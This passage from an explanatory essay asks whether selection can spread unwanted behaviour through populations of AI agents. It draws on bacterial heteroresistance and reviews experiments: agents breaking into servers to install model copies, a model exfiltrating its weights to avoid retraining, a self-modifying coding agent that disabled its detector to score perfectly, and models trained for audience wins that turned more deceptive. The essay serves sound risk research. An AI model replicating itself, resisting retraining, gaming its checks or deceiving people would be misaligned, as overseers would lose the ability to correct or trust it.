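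A variant that leaves its carriers with fewer successors may still persist at a low level if it keeps arising. When new carriers appear at a rate u per copy and each carrier leaves a fraction c fewer successors than other agents, the variant's share settles at about u/c. If one copy in 100,000 picks up the line and carriers leave 10% fewer successors, about one agent in 10,000 will carry it at any time. If the environment changes so that carriers leave more successors than other agents, for instance because managers stop checking for missing complaints, the variant can spread from the existing carriers.

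Finally, the trait may be unrelated to fitness. If its relative fitness is exactly 1, the odds rule predicts no change in its share. The share will still drift a little by chance, and the descendants of a single carrier in a population of a million have a one in a million chance of eventually taking over. Similarly, if misbehaviour is equally common among variants that reproduce fast and variants that reproduce slowly, the covariance between misbehaviour and fitness is zero. Selection can then change the mix of variants without changing the average rate of misbehaviour.

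The mathematics doesn't establish whether AI agents in real deployments copy one another faithfully enough, and differ enough in fitness, for selection to make a rare variant common. Researchers have measured this whole process in bacteria.

### Antibiotic heteroresistance

Doctors face a similar problem when they choose an antibiotic. In heteroresistance, most of the bacteria in a patient's infection are susceptible to a drug, but a small minority are resistant. That minority is typically between one in 10 million and one in 10,000 cells, according to *Three concurrent mechanisms generate gene copy number variation and transient antibiotic heteroresistance*. The drug kills or holds back the susceptible cells, which gives the resistant ones a very high relative fitness.

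Many of these cells are resistant because they carry extra copies of a resistance gene in a row. The resistance is often unstable and can reduce the cells' fitness, so it tends to fade without the drug. *The highly dynamic nature of bacterial heteroresistance impairs its clinical detection* reports that resistant subpopulations sometimes become susceptible again in fewer than 50 generations. This kind of resistance resembles the fitness-reducing variant that keeps arising and stays rare until the environment changes.

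Researchers have measured this change in bacteria. *The dynamic distribution of genetic tandem amplifications* used very deep DNA sequencing on a strain of *Escherichia coli* to count extra gene copies at frequencies as low as one in 100,000. The extra copies became more common under the antibiotic combination piperacillin–tazobactam and partly declined after the researchers removed it. In laboratory cultures of another species, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, resistant cells gradually became the majority under antibiotics, according to *Overview of heteroresistance to multiple antibiotics in clinical Klebsiella pneumoniae isolates*.

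Resistance in bacteria is by definition the ability to grow in the presence of the drug, so nobody has to show separately that the trait brings more descendants. For an agent that deletes complaints, somebody does have to show that deleting them brings the agent more descendants.

#### How the standard test misses it

Hospitals usually test for antibiotic resistance by disk diffusion. A laboratory spreads the patient's bacteria on a plate, puts a disk of antibiotic in the middle, and measures the clear zone around it where the drug has stopped growth. European guidelines treat colonies inside this zone as a sign of resistance to the drugs in question, but Heyman, Jonsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Prevalence, misclassification, and clinical consequences of the heteroresistant phenotype in Escherichia coli* that the zone often contains too few cells to include a rare resistant one.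 If one cell in a million is resistant and the zone contains 100,000 cells, about nine plates in ten will show no resistant colonies.

Population analysis profiling is the reference test. The laboratory grows a large culture, spreads it on a series of plates with rising concentrations of the antibiotic, and counts the colonies on each. Dividing each count by the number of cells spread on that plate gives the share of cells that can grow at that concentration. The resulting curve shows how many cells are resistant and how resistant they are. The method can find one resistant cell in millions because it deliberately selects for resistance, using the antibiotic to clear away the other cells.

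Heyman and colleagues counted a strain as heteroresistant if at least one cell in ten million could grow at eight times the antibiotic concentration that the main population tolerates, and if that concentration was high enough to count as clinical resistance. They required all the cells of a strain to come from a single clone, which rules out a patient with two different infections. Profiling is laborious and expensive, so hospitals rarely use it. Screening first saves some of the work. In *Machine learning detection of heteroresistance in Escherichia coli*, researchers grew each of 474 strains from a single colony and first tested them on plates with just two antibiotic concentrations.

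#### How common it is

Heyman and colleagues tested stored bacteria from 255 patients with *E. coli* bloodstream infections in the Uppsala region of Sweden. They found heteroresistance to gentamicin in 43% of the strains, to piperacillin–tazobactam in 9%, and to cefotaxime in only one strain. Routine results were available for 125 of these cases, and the hospital laboratory had reported the bacteria as susceptible in 120 of them.

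The frequency of heteroresistance varies as widely in other species. Heidarian, Guliaev and colleagues (2024), in *High prevalence of heteroresistance in Staphylococcus aureus*, tested 40 strains against six antibiotics and found that 69% were heteroresistant to gentamicin but none to vancomycin or linezolid. Knowing that most cells are susceptible therefore tells us little about whether a resistant minority is present, and a result for one drug does not apply to another.

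#### How far it predicts treatment failure

The evidence that these rare cells harm patients is weaker than the evidence that they exist. The Uppsala study found no link between heteroresistance and its main outcome, how long patients stayed in hospital. Doctors were also no more likely to switch drugs when a patient's infection was heteroresistant. When the researchers ignored which antibiotic each patient had received, they found no link between heteroresistance and any bad outcome.

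Outcomes differed among patients who received gentamicin. Of the 20 whose bacteria were heteroresistant to it, five went into intensive care and six died within 90 days. Of the 18 whose bacteria were not, none went into intensive care and none died. We would expect this pattern if treatment had selected the resistant cells, but the groups were small and differed from the start. Only 35% of the heteroresistant group had an infection that began in the urinary tract, which is usually less dangerous, compared with 94% of the other group. The patients also received other antibiotics, so gentamicin's own effect is hard to isolate. Among eight patients who received piperacillin–tazobactam and had strains heteroresistant to it, two needed intermediate care, a higher proportion than in the comparison group, but none died.

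*Vancomycin heteroresistance (hVISA) in MRSA links to treatment failure* (Fatsis-Kavalopoulos, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from a hospital in Seoul, found a similar contrast. It followed 842 patients with bloodstream infections of MRSA, a form of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists many common antibiotics. In 22% of them, the bacteria were heteroresistant to vancomycin, a standard treatment. After adjustment for other differences between patients, heteroresistance was associated with about a one-third lower risk of death, perhaps because resistance slows the bacteria's growth. But patients with heteroresistant bacteria who received vancomycin had two and a half times the risk of death of everyone else in the study.

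These figures depend heavily on the adjustments. Before adjustment, 32% of patients with heteroresistant bacteria died within 90 days, compared with 30% of the others. Doctors chose who received vancomycin, so the treated patients may have differed in ways that the researchers could not correct for. The measurement is also uncertain, since profiling and a related method disagreed on a third of the 96 strains that the laboratory tested with both.

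The number of resistant cells may also matter. *Heteroresistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis* cites research that found heteroresistance in 75% of tuberculosis patients whose treatment failed and 25% of those whose treatment succeeded. It also cites a study of newly diagnosed patients in which resistant subpopulations of less than 5% barely affected the outcome. A July 2026 review, *Bacterial heteroresistance mechanisms, dynamics, and emerging diagnostic approaches*, concludes that heteroresistance is linked to treatment failure in some settings and that this failure is probabilistic. A patient's immune system or a second drug may kill the resistant cells before they become numerous, just as a favoured variant may die out while it has few carriers.

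## Do AI agents meet the conditions for selection?

Selection can change a population of agents only if the agents differ (variation), successors resemble the agents they came from (heredity), and some variants leave more successors than others (unequal reproduction). Bacteria copy themselves and pass on nearly all of their genes, so a drug that kills most of them is enough to start selection. AI agents have no built-in way of reproducing, but they meet all three conditions to some degree today, mostly because people choose which models, prompts and notes to copy. It is much less clear whether those choices spread unwanted behaviour.

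Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn the conditions into a checklist for regulators. They add two practical requirements, that the system can start new copies of itself and that it has access to things like web browsers, cloud computing or a company's workflows. They sum up the question as "Can this system become a lineage?" The two added requirements matter most for agents that spread on their own, because agents that people copy can form lineages without meeting either.

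### Variation

In the experiments described so far, a new prompt or summary was enough to change a model's behaviour, so there is little doubt that variants can differ. Variants also arise without planning. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. The inbox agents' notes are a more limited example.

Many differences between agents have nothing to do with misbehaviour. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents copy themselves to other computers, and each copy had its own file locations, start-up scripts and configuration. These differences probably didn't affect how willing the copies were to break rules. If so, selection among the copies would not have changed that willingness.

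It is an open question how much ordinary customers' agents differ in how often they misbehave. Many agents run on the same few models, which probably makes these differences smaller. For the same reason, a harmful line in one agent's notes is likely to have much the same effect in another's.

### Six channels of inheritance

An agent can pass on its traits through several channels. The fidelity column in this table contains inferences from how each channel works, not measurements.

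| Channel | Likely fidelity | Who usually decides what to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | exact | the developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Fine-tuned and merged models | high for most abilities, uncertain for a rare tendency | developers and users, often guided by benchmarks and popularity |
| Training on another model's outputs | partial | the developer of the new model |
| Prompts and skill files | exact for the text, lower for behaviour if the model changes | users and the market for ready-made set-ups |
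| Long-term memory | exact if copied whole, lower after each summary | the agent writes it, the user keeps, copies or wipes it |
| Successors that agents write | unknown, perhaps low | the agent, within limits that people set |

A model's weights can be copied exactly. Developers decide how many copies of a closed model run, while anyone with the hardware can copy an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published. But a copy can behave very differently from its parent when its situation changes. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused to attack the first target in 77 of 124 runs, the second in none of 114 and the third in 327 of 421. These figures do not measure copying errors, because the targets differed and the researchers varied the wording of the prompts.

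Fine-tuning trains a copy of a model further, and merging combines the weights of two or more models. According to Rana and Singh, Müller and colleagues regard the products of both as genetic material. Most of a parent model's abilities probably survive either process, but a particular tendency may not. Air and colleagues note that fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's safety training. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cites research in which narrowly targeted training changed a model's behaviour much more broadly. So a successor can lose or gain a tendency without anyone having trained it to.

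The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers can precisely reverse a change to a model's text but not a change to its weights. That seems overstated for a developer who kept the old weights file, though going back is harder if thousands of users have built their own versions on the changed model.

When developers train a model on another model's outputs, the new model can learn only from what those outputs contain. If the older model shows an unwanted behaviour in one output per 10,000, a training set of 100,000 outputs contains about ten examples, and a filter might catch most of them. Lin and colleagues describe self-rewarding models, which generate and score their own training examples. If such a model gives high scores to an unwanted behaviour, the next version trains on more examples of it.

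Prompts and skill files (stored instructions or code for recurring tasks) are the easiest things to copy, and users copy whatever seems to work. Copying preserves the text exactly, but its effect depends on the model that reads it. If a firm moves its inbox agent to a new model and keeps the line about empty inboxes, the new model may ignore it. Lin and colleagues also describe a "capability ratchet", in which a dangerous tool that proves useful can stay in an agent's library through every later generation.

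Memory is less stable, since agents rewrite their notes. If a line has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it has a 60% chance of surviving ten. If agents summarise ten times between copyings, the line's carriers would need a relative fitness of about 1.7 for it to spread. The true survival rate could be much higher, because summaries may preserve instructions that look important.

Lin and colleagues tested how well harmful content persists in Hermes, an open-source agent system designed to modify itself. They planted 40 attacks through Hermes's self-update route, and report that all 40 persisted and that its security scanner blocked only one. A blocked attack should not persist, so the researchers presumably scored the scanner separately. The result shows that an agent can carry harmful content from one session to the next, which heredity through memory requires. But attackers had written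 that content, and the test did not measure whether carrying it changes how many successors an agent leaves.

Agents can also write their successors, though for now they usually do it badly. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models to develop agent systems by themselves, but the results rarely matched what human engineers had built. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) extends this kind of test to the whole process of developing AI. It is hard to guess how much of its own character an agent would pass on to a successor. It doesn't have to pass on its habits, but it may reuse its own prompts and code because they are at hand.

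*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) describes fully autonomous self-evolution as an aspiration, not the current norm. The term "self-evolving" can also mislead, because it doesn't mean "subject to selection". Lin and colleagues apply it to an agent that uses feedback to improve itself, keeps the changes beyond one session, and decides for itself when and what to change. A single agent that improves its notes every night fits this definition, but there is no selection because it has no competing variants. Selection can also easily happen without self-evolving agents, for example when ten thousand firms copy one another's prompts.

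### Who leaves more successors

People use some models, prompts and skills far more than others, so these clearly reproduce at unequal rates. Rana and Singh list benchmarks, user engagement and market performance among the forces that could drive these differences. Researchers also breed prompts on purpose, as *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) did in a simulated economy.

It is hard to tell whether the variants that people copy misbehave more than the rest. A prompt may become popular because it is cheap to run, and agents with cheap prompts may behave no worse than agents with expensive ones. But *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* points out that a fixed but biased evaluator can distort selection. A manager who judges inbox agents only by how empty the inbox is would be such an evaluator. The covariance between misbehavior and copying in the Price equation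 depends on how common such managers are, and on how many of the agents they favor emptied the inbox by deleting messages.

Some reproduction is so centralised that the growth equations describe it poorly. A developer can replace every agent's weights in a day. This removes all the variation in weights but leaves each customer's prompts and notes in place, so lineages of text can persist through several changes of model. A vendor can also push one template to all its customers, and a bad line in that template would go from rare to universal in a single generation without any competition.

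### Can agents copy themselves?

When an agent reproduces on its own, people no longer decide what to copy. Researchers have tested this ability in increasingly complete ways.

UK AISI's 2025 benchmark, *RepliBench*, divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping control of the new machines. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best of the seven models tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts meets it. All the models failed the identity check that banks and similar services use, and they struggled to set up agents that would keep running. Because AISI tested each ability separately and used simulated services where it could, passing every test would not show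 that a model can replicate, though failing one is evidence that it cannot.

Pan and colleagues reported in the same year that a model with 32 billion parameters copied itself in 70% of attempts. But according to Air and colleagues, the model had direct access to the target machine from the start. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compared these two studies and called the evidence on replication speculative and conflicting. It noted that neither study showed sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles.

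#### The Palisade experiment

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade combined more of the steps in one test. They prompted an agent to break into a named server and install a working copy of a model there. The agent had to find a weakness in the server's web application, extract login details, take control of the machine, transfer the weights and software, and start the model. A run counted as a success if the copy answered a request.

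| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The last column measures capability, since it leaves out runs in which the agent refused. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B look equal there, but when refusals are counted, GPT-5.4 produced a copy in 15% of its runs and Qwen3.6-27B in 27%. Only the Qwen models copied themselves in the full sense. The Claude and GPT agents run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead.

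The researchers then tested whether copies could make further copies. Excluding refusals, copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of attempts on a second target and 6% on a third. In most of these runs, the researchers saved a successful copy and started the next attempt from it. They also ran one continuous chain with Qwen3.6-27B, which had no help after the first prompt. It spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. A single chain is little evidence of how often this would happen.

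A self-copying lineage lasts only if each agent leaves more than one successor on average. At a success rate of 9%, each agent would need to attack at least a dozen suitable machines, and at 6% about 16. The experiment did not test whether an agent could find these machines, because the prompt named the target and the researchers had placed it where the agent could reach it. Air and colleagues expect this search to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, because few servers on the internet have graphics processors large enough to run such a model, and the agent would also have to be able to break into the ones it found.

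The targets were easy in other ways too. Each had a single simple weakness, kept its login details where real applications rarely keep them, and lacked the firewalls and intrusion detection that companies use. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He also thinks a company that monitors its network would notice the agent transferring 100 gigabytes each time it took over a new machine. Air and colleagues reply in part that transfers of this size are routine in AI work. Both may be right, since such transfers may be routine on some networks and unusual on others.

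Evolution requires more than self-copying. The copies had the same weights and prompt as their parents, and the experimenters stopped the chain after three steps, so variants had no chance to compete.

#### Smaller models, and whether agents try

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported tests on smaller targets, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. These devices are often poorly secured and far more numerous than servers with large processors. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some of the security steps removed. Anthropic estimates that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past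 rate. The accuracy of this extrapolation depends partly on how well it accounts for the missing security steps.

All of this concerns what agents can do, but the evidence on whether they try to replicate without being told to is mixed. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave more than 20 agents ordinary work under operational pressure and measured how often they replicated without control. Air and colleagues report that over half attempted it when they had access to Kubernetes, software that runs copies of programs across many computers. Starting extra copies this way is much easier than breaking into a stranger's server, and closer to what an agent in a company might do. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude-sonnet-4 both succeeded in every replication attempt, but they behaved very differently under pressure.

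Special circumstances can also make models try to escape. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after being trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. AISI observed no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although the success rate it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

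### Why selection might favour bad behaviour

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known argument that selection will shape AI agents in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that competition pushes companies and armed forces to hand more work and freedom to AI agents. Under that pressure, he argues, agents that deceive people or gain power will tend to do better than others, and selfishness will spread as it often has in nature. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists selection pressures as one of several sources of risk. These include pressures from training and from developers' and users' choices, so the risk does not depend on agents reproducing by themselves.

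Müller and colleagues go further and argue that evolution could act on an AI system's components, its learning rules and the conditions of its deployment. They think systems that evolve this way may soon emerge from current trends. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolution tends to produce selfish actors, and Müller warns that evolving AI would be "particularly hard to control". Müller and colleagues think this danger could arrive well before AI matches human intelligence.

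Lin and colleagues treat this as a security problem. They list selective amplification and the inheritance of acquired vulnerabilities among the amplifying effects. They also warn that harmful knowledge can spread through shared memory, though that is contagion rather than selection.

#### Is it a Simpson's paradox?

In the inbox example, the average rate rises only because the mix of variants changes, which statisticians call a composition effect. This is not quite a Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group reverses when the groups are combined. No variant's rate changes in the example, so there is no trend within the groups to reverse.

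A population's deletion rate can rise even when every variant's rate falls. Suppose a software update lowers the common variant's rate from 0.01% to 0.005% and the bad variant's from 50% to 40%, while the bad variant's share of the population grows from 0.1% to 30%. The population's rate then rises from about 0.06% to about 12%. A developer who looked only at each variant's trend would conclude that the update had worked.

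In neither case can the population fail if every variant passes. The population's rate is an average of its variants' rates, so if every variant's true rate is below 1%, changing their shares cannot push the population's rate above 1%. If the population exceeds the limit, testers missed a variant or measured one badly, or the agents' behaviour changed, perhaps because they influenced one another. In Cadotte's example of a population that exceeds its certified limit, the variant that spread would have failed if tested separately.

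### The domestication argument

*The Selfish Machine*, by Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, argues against expecting selfish AI. They accept that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive, and that intelligent aliens who evolved by it might share human vices such as a hunger for power. But they argue that breeders can change what selection produces by deciding which animals reproduce. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry writes that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. On this view, developers and users control the reproduction of AI, so we should expect systems that suit people, much as dogs do. Boudry and Friederich worry only about AI that goes feral, meaning that it reproduces outside human control. Their distinction between bred and feral AI is close to the one Müller and colleagues draw between breeder and ecosystem scenarios.

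Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong too. Breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour, and such tests have limited power to rule out rare catastrophic failures. The arithmetic of clean test results supports them on this point. They add that useful systems are often harder to control, so breeders who select for usefulness may give up some control without meaning to. In animal breeding, for example, people who bred dogs for flat faces unintentionally produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

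In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that developers will probably have to judge AI by its surface features, and that this carries some risk. He replies that breeders did the same for millennia without knowing any genetics, and still produced domestic animals. This answers the worry that AI would turn wild under human control, but not the worry about side effects, since breeding caused side effects in flat-faced dogs even though they were fully domesticated.

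Boudry also argues that deception in nature serves the deceiver's reproduction. A moth with false markings on its wings leaves more offspring if the markings work. A deployed language model has no such stake, he writes, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is right about a single copy of a model whose weights stay the same whatever it does, but less clearly right about prompts and notes. If managers copy the set-up with the tidiest inbox, a set-up that hides its deletions leaves more copies because of the deception, even if the agent, like the moth, doesn't want anything.

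Part of the disagreement is about what selection would have to achieve. Boudry thinks evolution in the wild could create systems with their own drives and an instinct for self-preservation, but only after millions of rounds of reproduction. Building a complex new trait may well take that long, but an existing variant can become common much faster. If its relative fitness is 2, a variant that starts at one in a million becomes common in about 20 generations. The argument about propensity tests depends only on this faster process, so someone can agree with Boudry that AI agents will not become selfish creatures and still expect a bad line in the notes to spread.

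Müller and colleagues rely too heavily on the replication experiments when judging how close the feral scenario is. They cite the Palisade work as evidence of unauthorised self-copying, but the agents there were following a prompt that told them to copy. They acknowledge that the copying did not result from evolution. They also invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying precautions, because the possible harm includes the collapse of human society. Boudry objects that the principle has done harm elsewhere, for example by delaying vaccines. Yet he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so they disagree more about how near the danger is than about policy.

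Which of them is right about the feral scenario depends on whether an agent outside human control can find and keep enough machines to replace itself. No published test has combined that search with realistic defences. For agents under human control, the answer depends on how often people notice misbehaviour before they copy a set-up. If managers notice often enough, the line about empty inboxes dies out, as Boudry would expect, but if they rarely notice, it can spread through a population of agents bred to behave well.

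## Has unwanted behaviour been seen to spread through a population of agents?

Unwanted behaviour has spread among agents in several experiments and in at least one real incident, but selection explains only some of these cases. Suppose a firm finds that its inbox agents now delete complaints far more often than before. Managers may have copied the set-ups of agents that delete complaints, which would be selection. The agents may have picked up the habit from a shared folder, which would be contagion. Or the vendor may have sent every agent the same faulty update, which would be a common cause, with no agent influencing another.

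With good records, researchers can distinguish selection, contagion and a common cause. Under selection, new copies can change the mix of behaviours in the population while existing agents keep their habits. Under contagion, existing agents change after contact with an agent or file that carries the behaviour. A common cause also changes agents that had no such contact.

A test of one common variant can reveal susceptibility to contagion if the tester shows the agent the right message, but it can't reveal a rare variant that selection later spreads. Repeating the same test after the update could also detect a common cause.

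### Selection in a simulated market

The clearest evidence of selection comes from *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, because the experimenters controlled which agents left successors. Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent in a population attempted the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

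Each agent started with 1,000 units of play money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it was fined 500 for each wrong answer. In another, it paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had a language model write a variation of that survivor's prompt, and gave the new prompt to a new agent. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and did not know about the payments, so they could not adapt to the market on purpose.

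In a neutral version without payments, the experimenters replaced two random agents each round with rewritten copies of other random agents, which showed how rewriting changes prompts without selection. The table gives averages over ten runs of each version.

| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Final share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
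| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 47% |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market although nothing there penalised accuracy. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and get more answers right. The correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82 across all agents, and nearly as high in the neutral version. Selection for short answers therefore also selected for wrong ones, so wrong answers had a positive covariance with fitness in the Price equation. By the end, prompts in this market contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory".

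In the neutral version, rewriting alone seemed to make agents wordier and more accurate, though with only ten runs the change was not statistically significant. This helps to rule out rewriting as the cause of the fall in accuracy in the token market, where selection must have overcome any such tendency.

Selection also worked quickly. An average starting agent in the token market lost 209 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. About 50 replacements per run, two and a half times the population size, cut accuracy by nearly three-quarters. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single starting agent.

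A test of the starting agents would have found an error rate of about 63%. By the last round the rate was 90% in one market and 6% in the other, so to predict both results, the tester would also have needed to know what each market rewarded.

The experiment has two limits as evidence for the argument about populations. First, the unwanted behaviour was getting sums wrong, not breaking a rule, and most of the starting agents' answers were already wrong. The experiment therefore shows that selection can make a common fault more common, but not that it can amplify a behaviour that starts at one in a million. Second, the experimenters designed the markets, whereas real customers who check the answers would presumably stop using an agent that is wrong nine times out of ten.

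### Cooperation over ten generations

Selection may also change how agents treat one another. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a game in which each agent decides how much of its resources to give to a partner, who receives double that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives generously, but in the short run an agent does better by keeping its resources and accepting gifts.

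After 12 rounds, the six richest agents went on to the next generation. Six new agents joined them and wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times for each of three models. All agents in a run used the same model.

Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative in three of the five runs. Groups of GPT-4o agents became poorer over the generations in all five, which means they gave less, though the absolute change was tiny. Several groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved at first, but then their cooperation collapsed.

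Small differences at the start may have decided the outcome for Claude. In the two runs that failed, agents in the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of their resources on average. In the three that succeeded, they gave 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation has to start above some threshold. Five runs are weak evidence for a threshold, because the two failures would have the two lowest starting levels one time in ten by chance. If there is a threshold, a tester would have had to distinguish 47% from 50% in the first generation to predict which runs would succeed.

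It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. The more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of the best Claude run and in two of the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This difference is part of the transmission term in the Price equation. The experiment had no neutral version to measure it, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they have not ruled it out. The agents also knew that only the best half would survive, so they could plan for it, unlike the agents in the simulated market.

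In another version, an agent could pay to punish its partner by taking away resources. Gemini agents did this in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer than without the option. Claude agents did it in only 0.06% and ended up richer. Because Gemini agents punished so often, a short test with the same option might well have revealed the tendency, but not its effect on the group over ten generations.

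### Deception under competition

Lying can itself bring an advantage, as El and Zou found in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) when they optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On simulated social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These increases occurred even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

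These percentages do not measure how common deception was initially. Training changed a model and the changed model replaced the old one, so deceptive agents did not come to outnumber honest ones by leaving more copies. If a company deployed the changed model to all its customers, every agent would become more deceptive at once, from a common cause. A test of the old model would not have predicted this, but a test of the new one probably would have found it, since no rare variant was involved.

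Agents can also become more deceptive without any training of their weights. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents bid for contracts, reflected on the results and rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. Each agent changed separately, so again there was no selection among agents. But if customers had copied the set-ups that won the most contracts, they would have copied the deceptive instructions too.

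The same review of earlier work mentions a study by Tian (2026) in which a language model wrote strategic guidance for two agents in a market, and the agents used it to coordinate their prices. Both agents got the guidance from the same source, so this isn't evidence that a harmful strategy spread from one to the other. A tester who examined either agent without the guidance would have tested a different variant from the one that coordinated prices.

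### Variants that defeat the test

Tests can also be a source of selection, as markets and audiences are. In Eicher's simulation, the alignment test favoured deceptive beliefs. Something similar happened with a real language model in *Darwin Godel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold while the weights of the underlying model stay the same. The system scores each new version and keeps an archive of versions, from which it chooses the parents of later ones. In the main experiment, the share of programming tasks that the best agent solved rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds, and the researchers found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

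They then used the system to try to fix a fault in the model, which sometimes wrote out the results of software tests it had never run when working on long tasks. The researchers ran the system for 150 rounds and scored each new version from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this in three programming tasks. One version scored 1.67 by avoiding the fault. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it had disabled the detector, which its instructions prohibited, and left the fault in place.

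A test of the original agent would have found the invented results but not the disabled detector, which appeared only later. A test of the cheating version that used the same detector would have ranked it above every honest version. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the work, Zhang and colleagues caught the problem because the system keeps a record of every change. They had also hidden the detector's code from the agent, because they had found that this sort of gaming happened more often when the agent could see the code.

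The result shows two steps of the argument about populations: a rare variant arose that cheated, and the selection process gave it the highest score. It does not show the cheating becoming common, which would require many later versions to descend from that variant.

An older experiment with much simpler programs did show a population adapting to a test. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, was studying evolution in small programs that copied themselves with occasional mutations. He wanted to remove any mutation that made a program copy itself faster, so he tested each mutant alone in a separate environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The population still kept getting faster, because the surviving programs stopped copying when they received the inputs used in the test.

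Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but some programs evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, after which it could copy itself faster in the main population. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main population.

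Repeating his isolated test would have helped only partly. A program that performs such a task half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten tests in a row. One that performs it 10% of the time has a 35% chance of passing all ten, though it also gains less from the task. None of these programs intended to deceive anyone. The test removed programs that behaved badly when tested, leaving ones that behaved badly elsewhere.

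### Groups that differ from their members

A group can also develop a bias when no agents reproduce. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired language-model agents at random and asked both to choose a name from a list. The agents gained points if their choices matched, lost points if they did not, and remembered only their recent rounds. Groups settled on a shared name without central coordination. They settled on some names much more often than others, even when individual agents had initially shown no preference between them.

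This bias arose from the way agents responded to one another's choices. A test of one agent with an empty memory would miss it, however often the tester repeated the test. Testing the agent with various histories of past rounds might have given some warning. The behaviour was harmless, but a group could presumably settle on a harmful convention in the same way.

#### Five simulated towns

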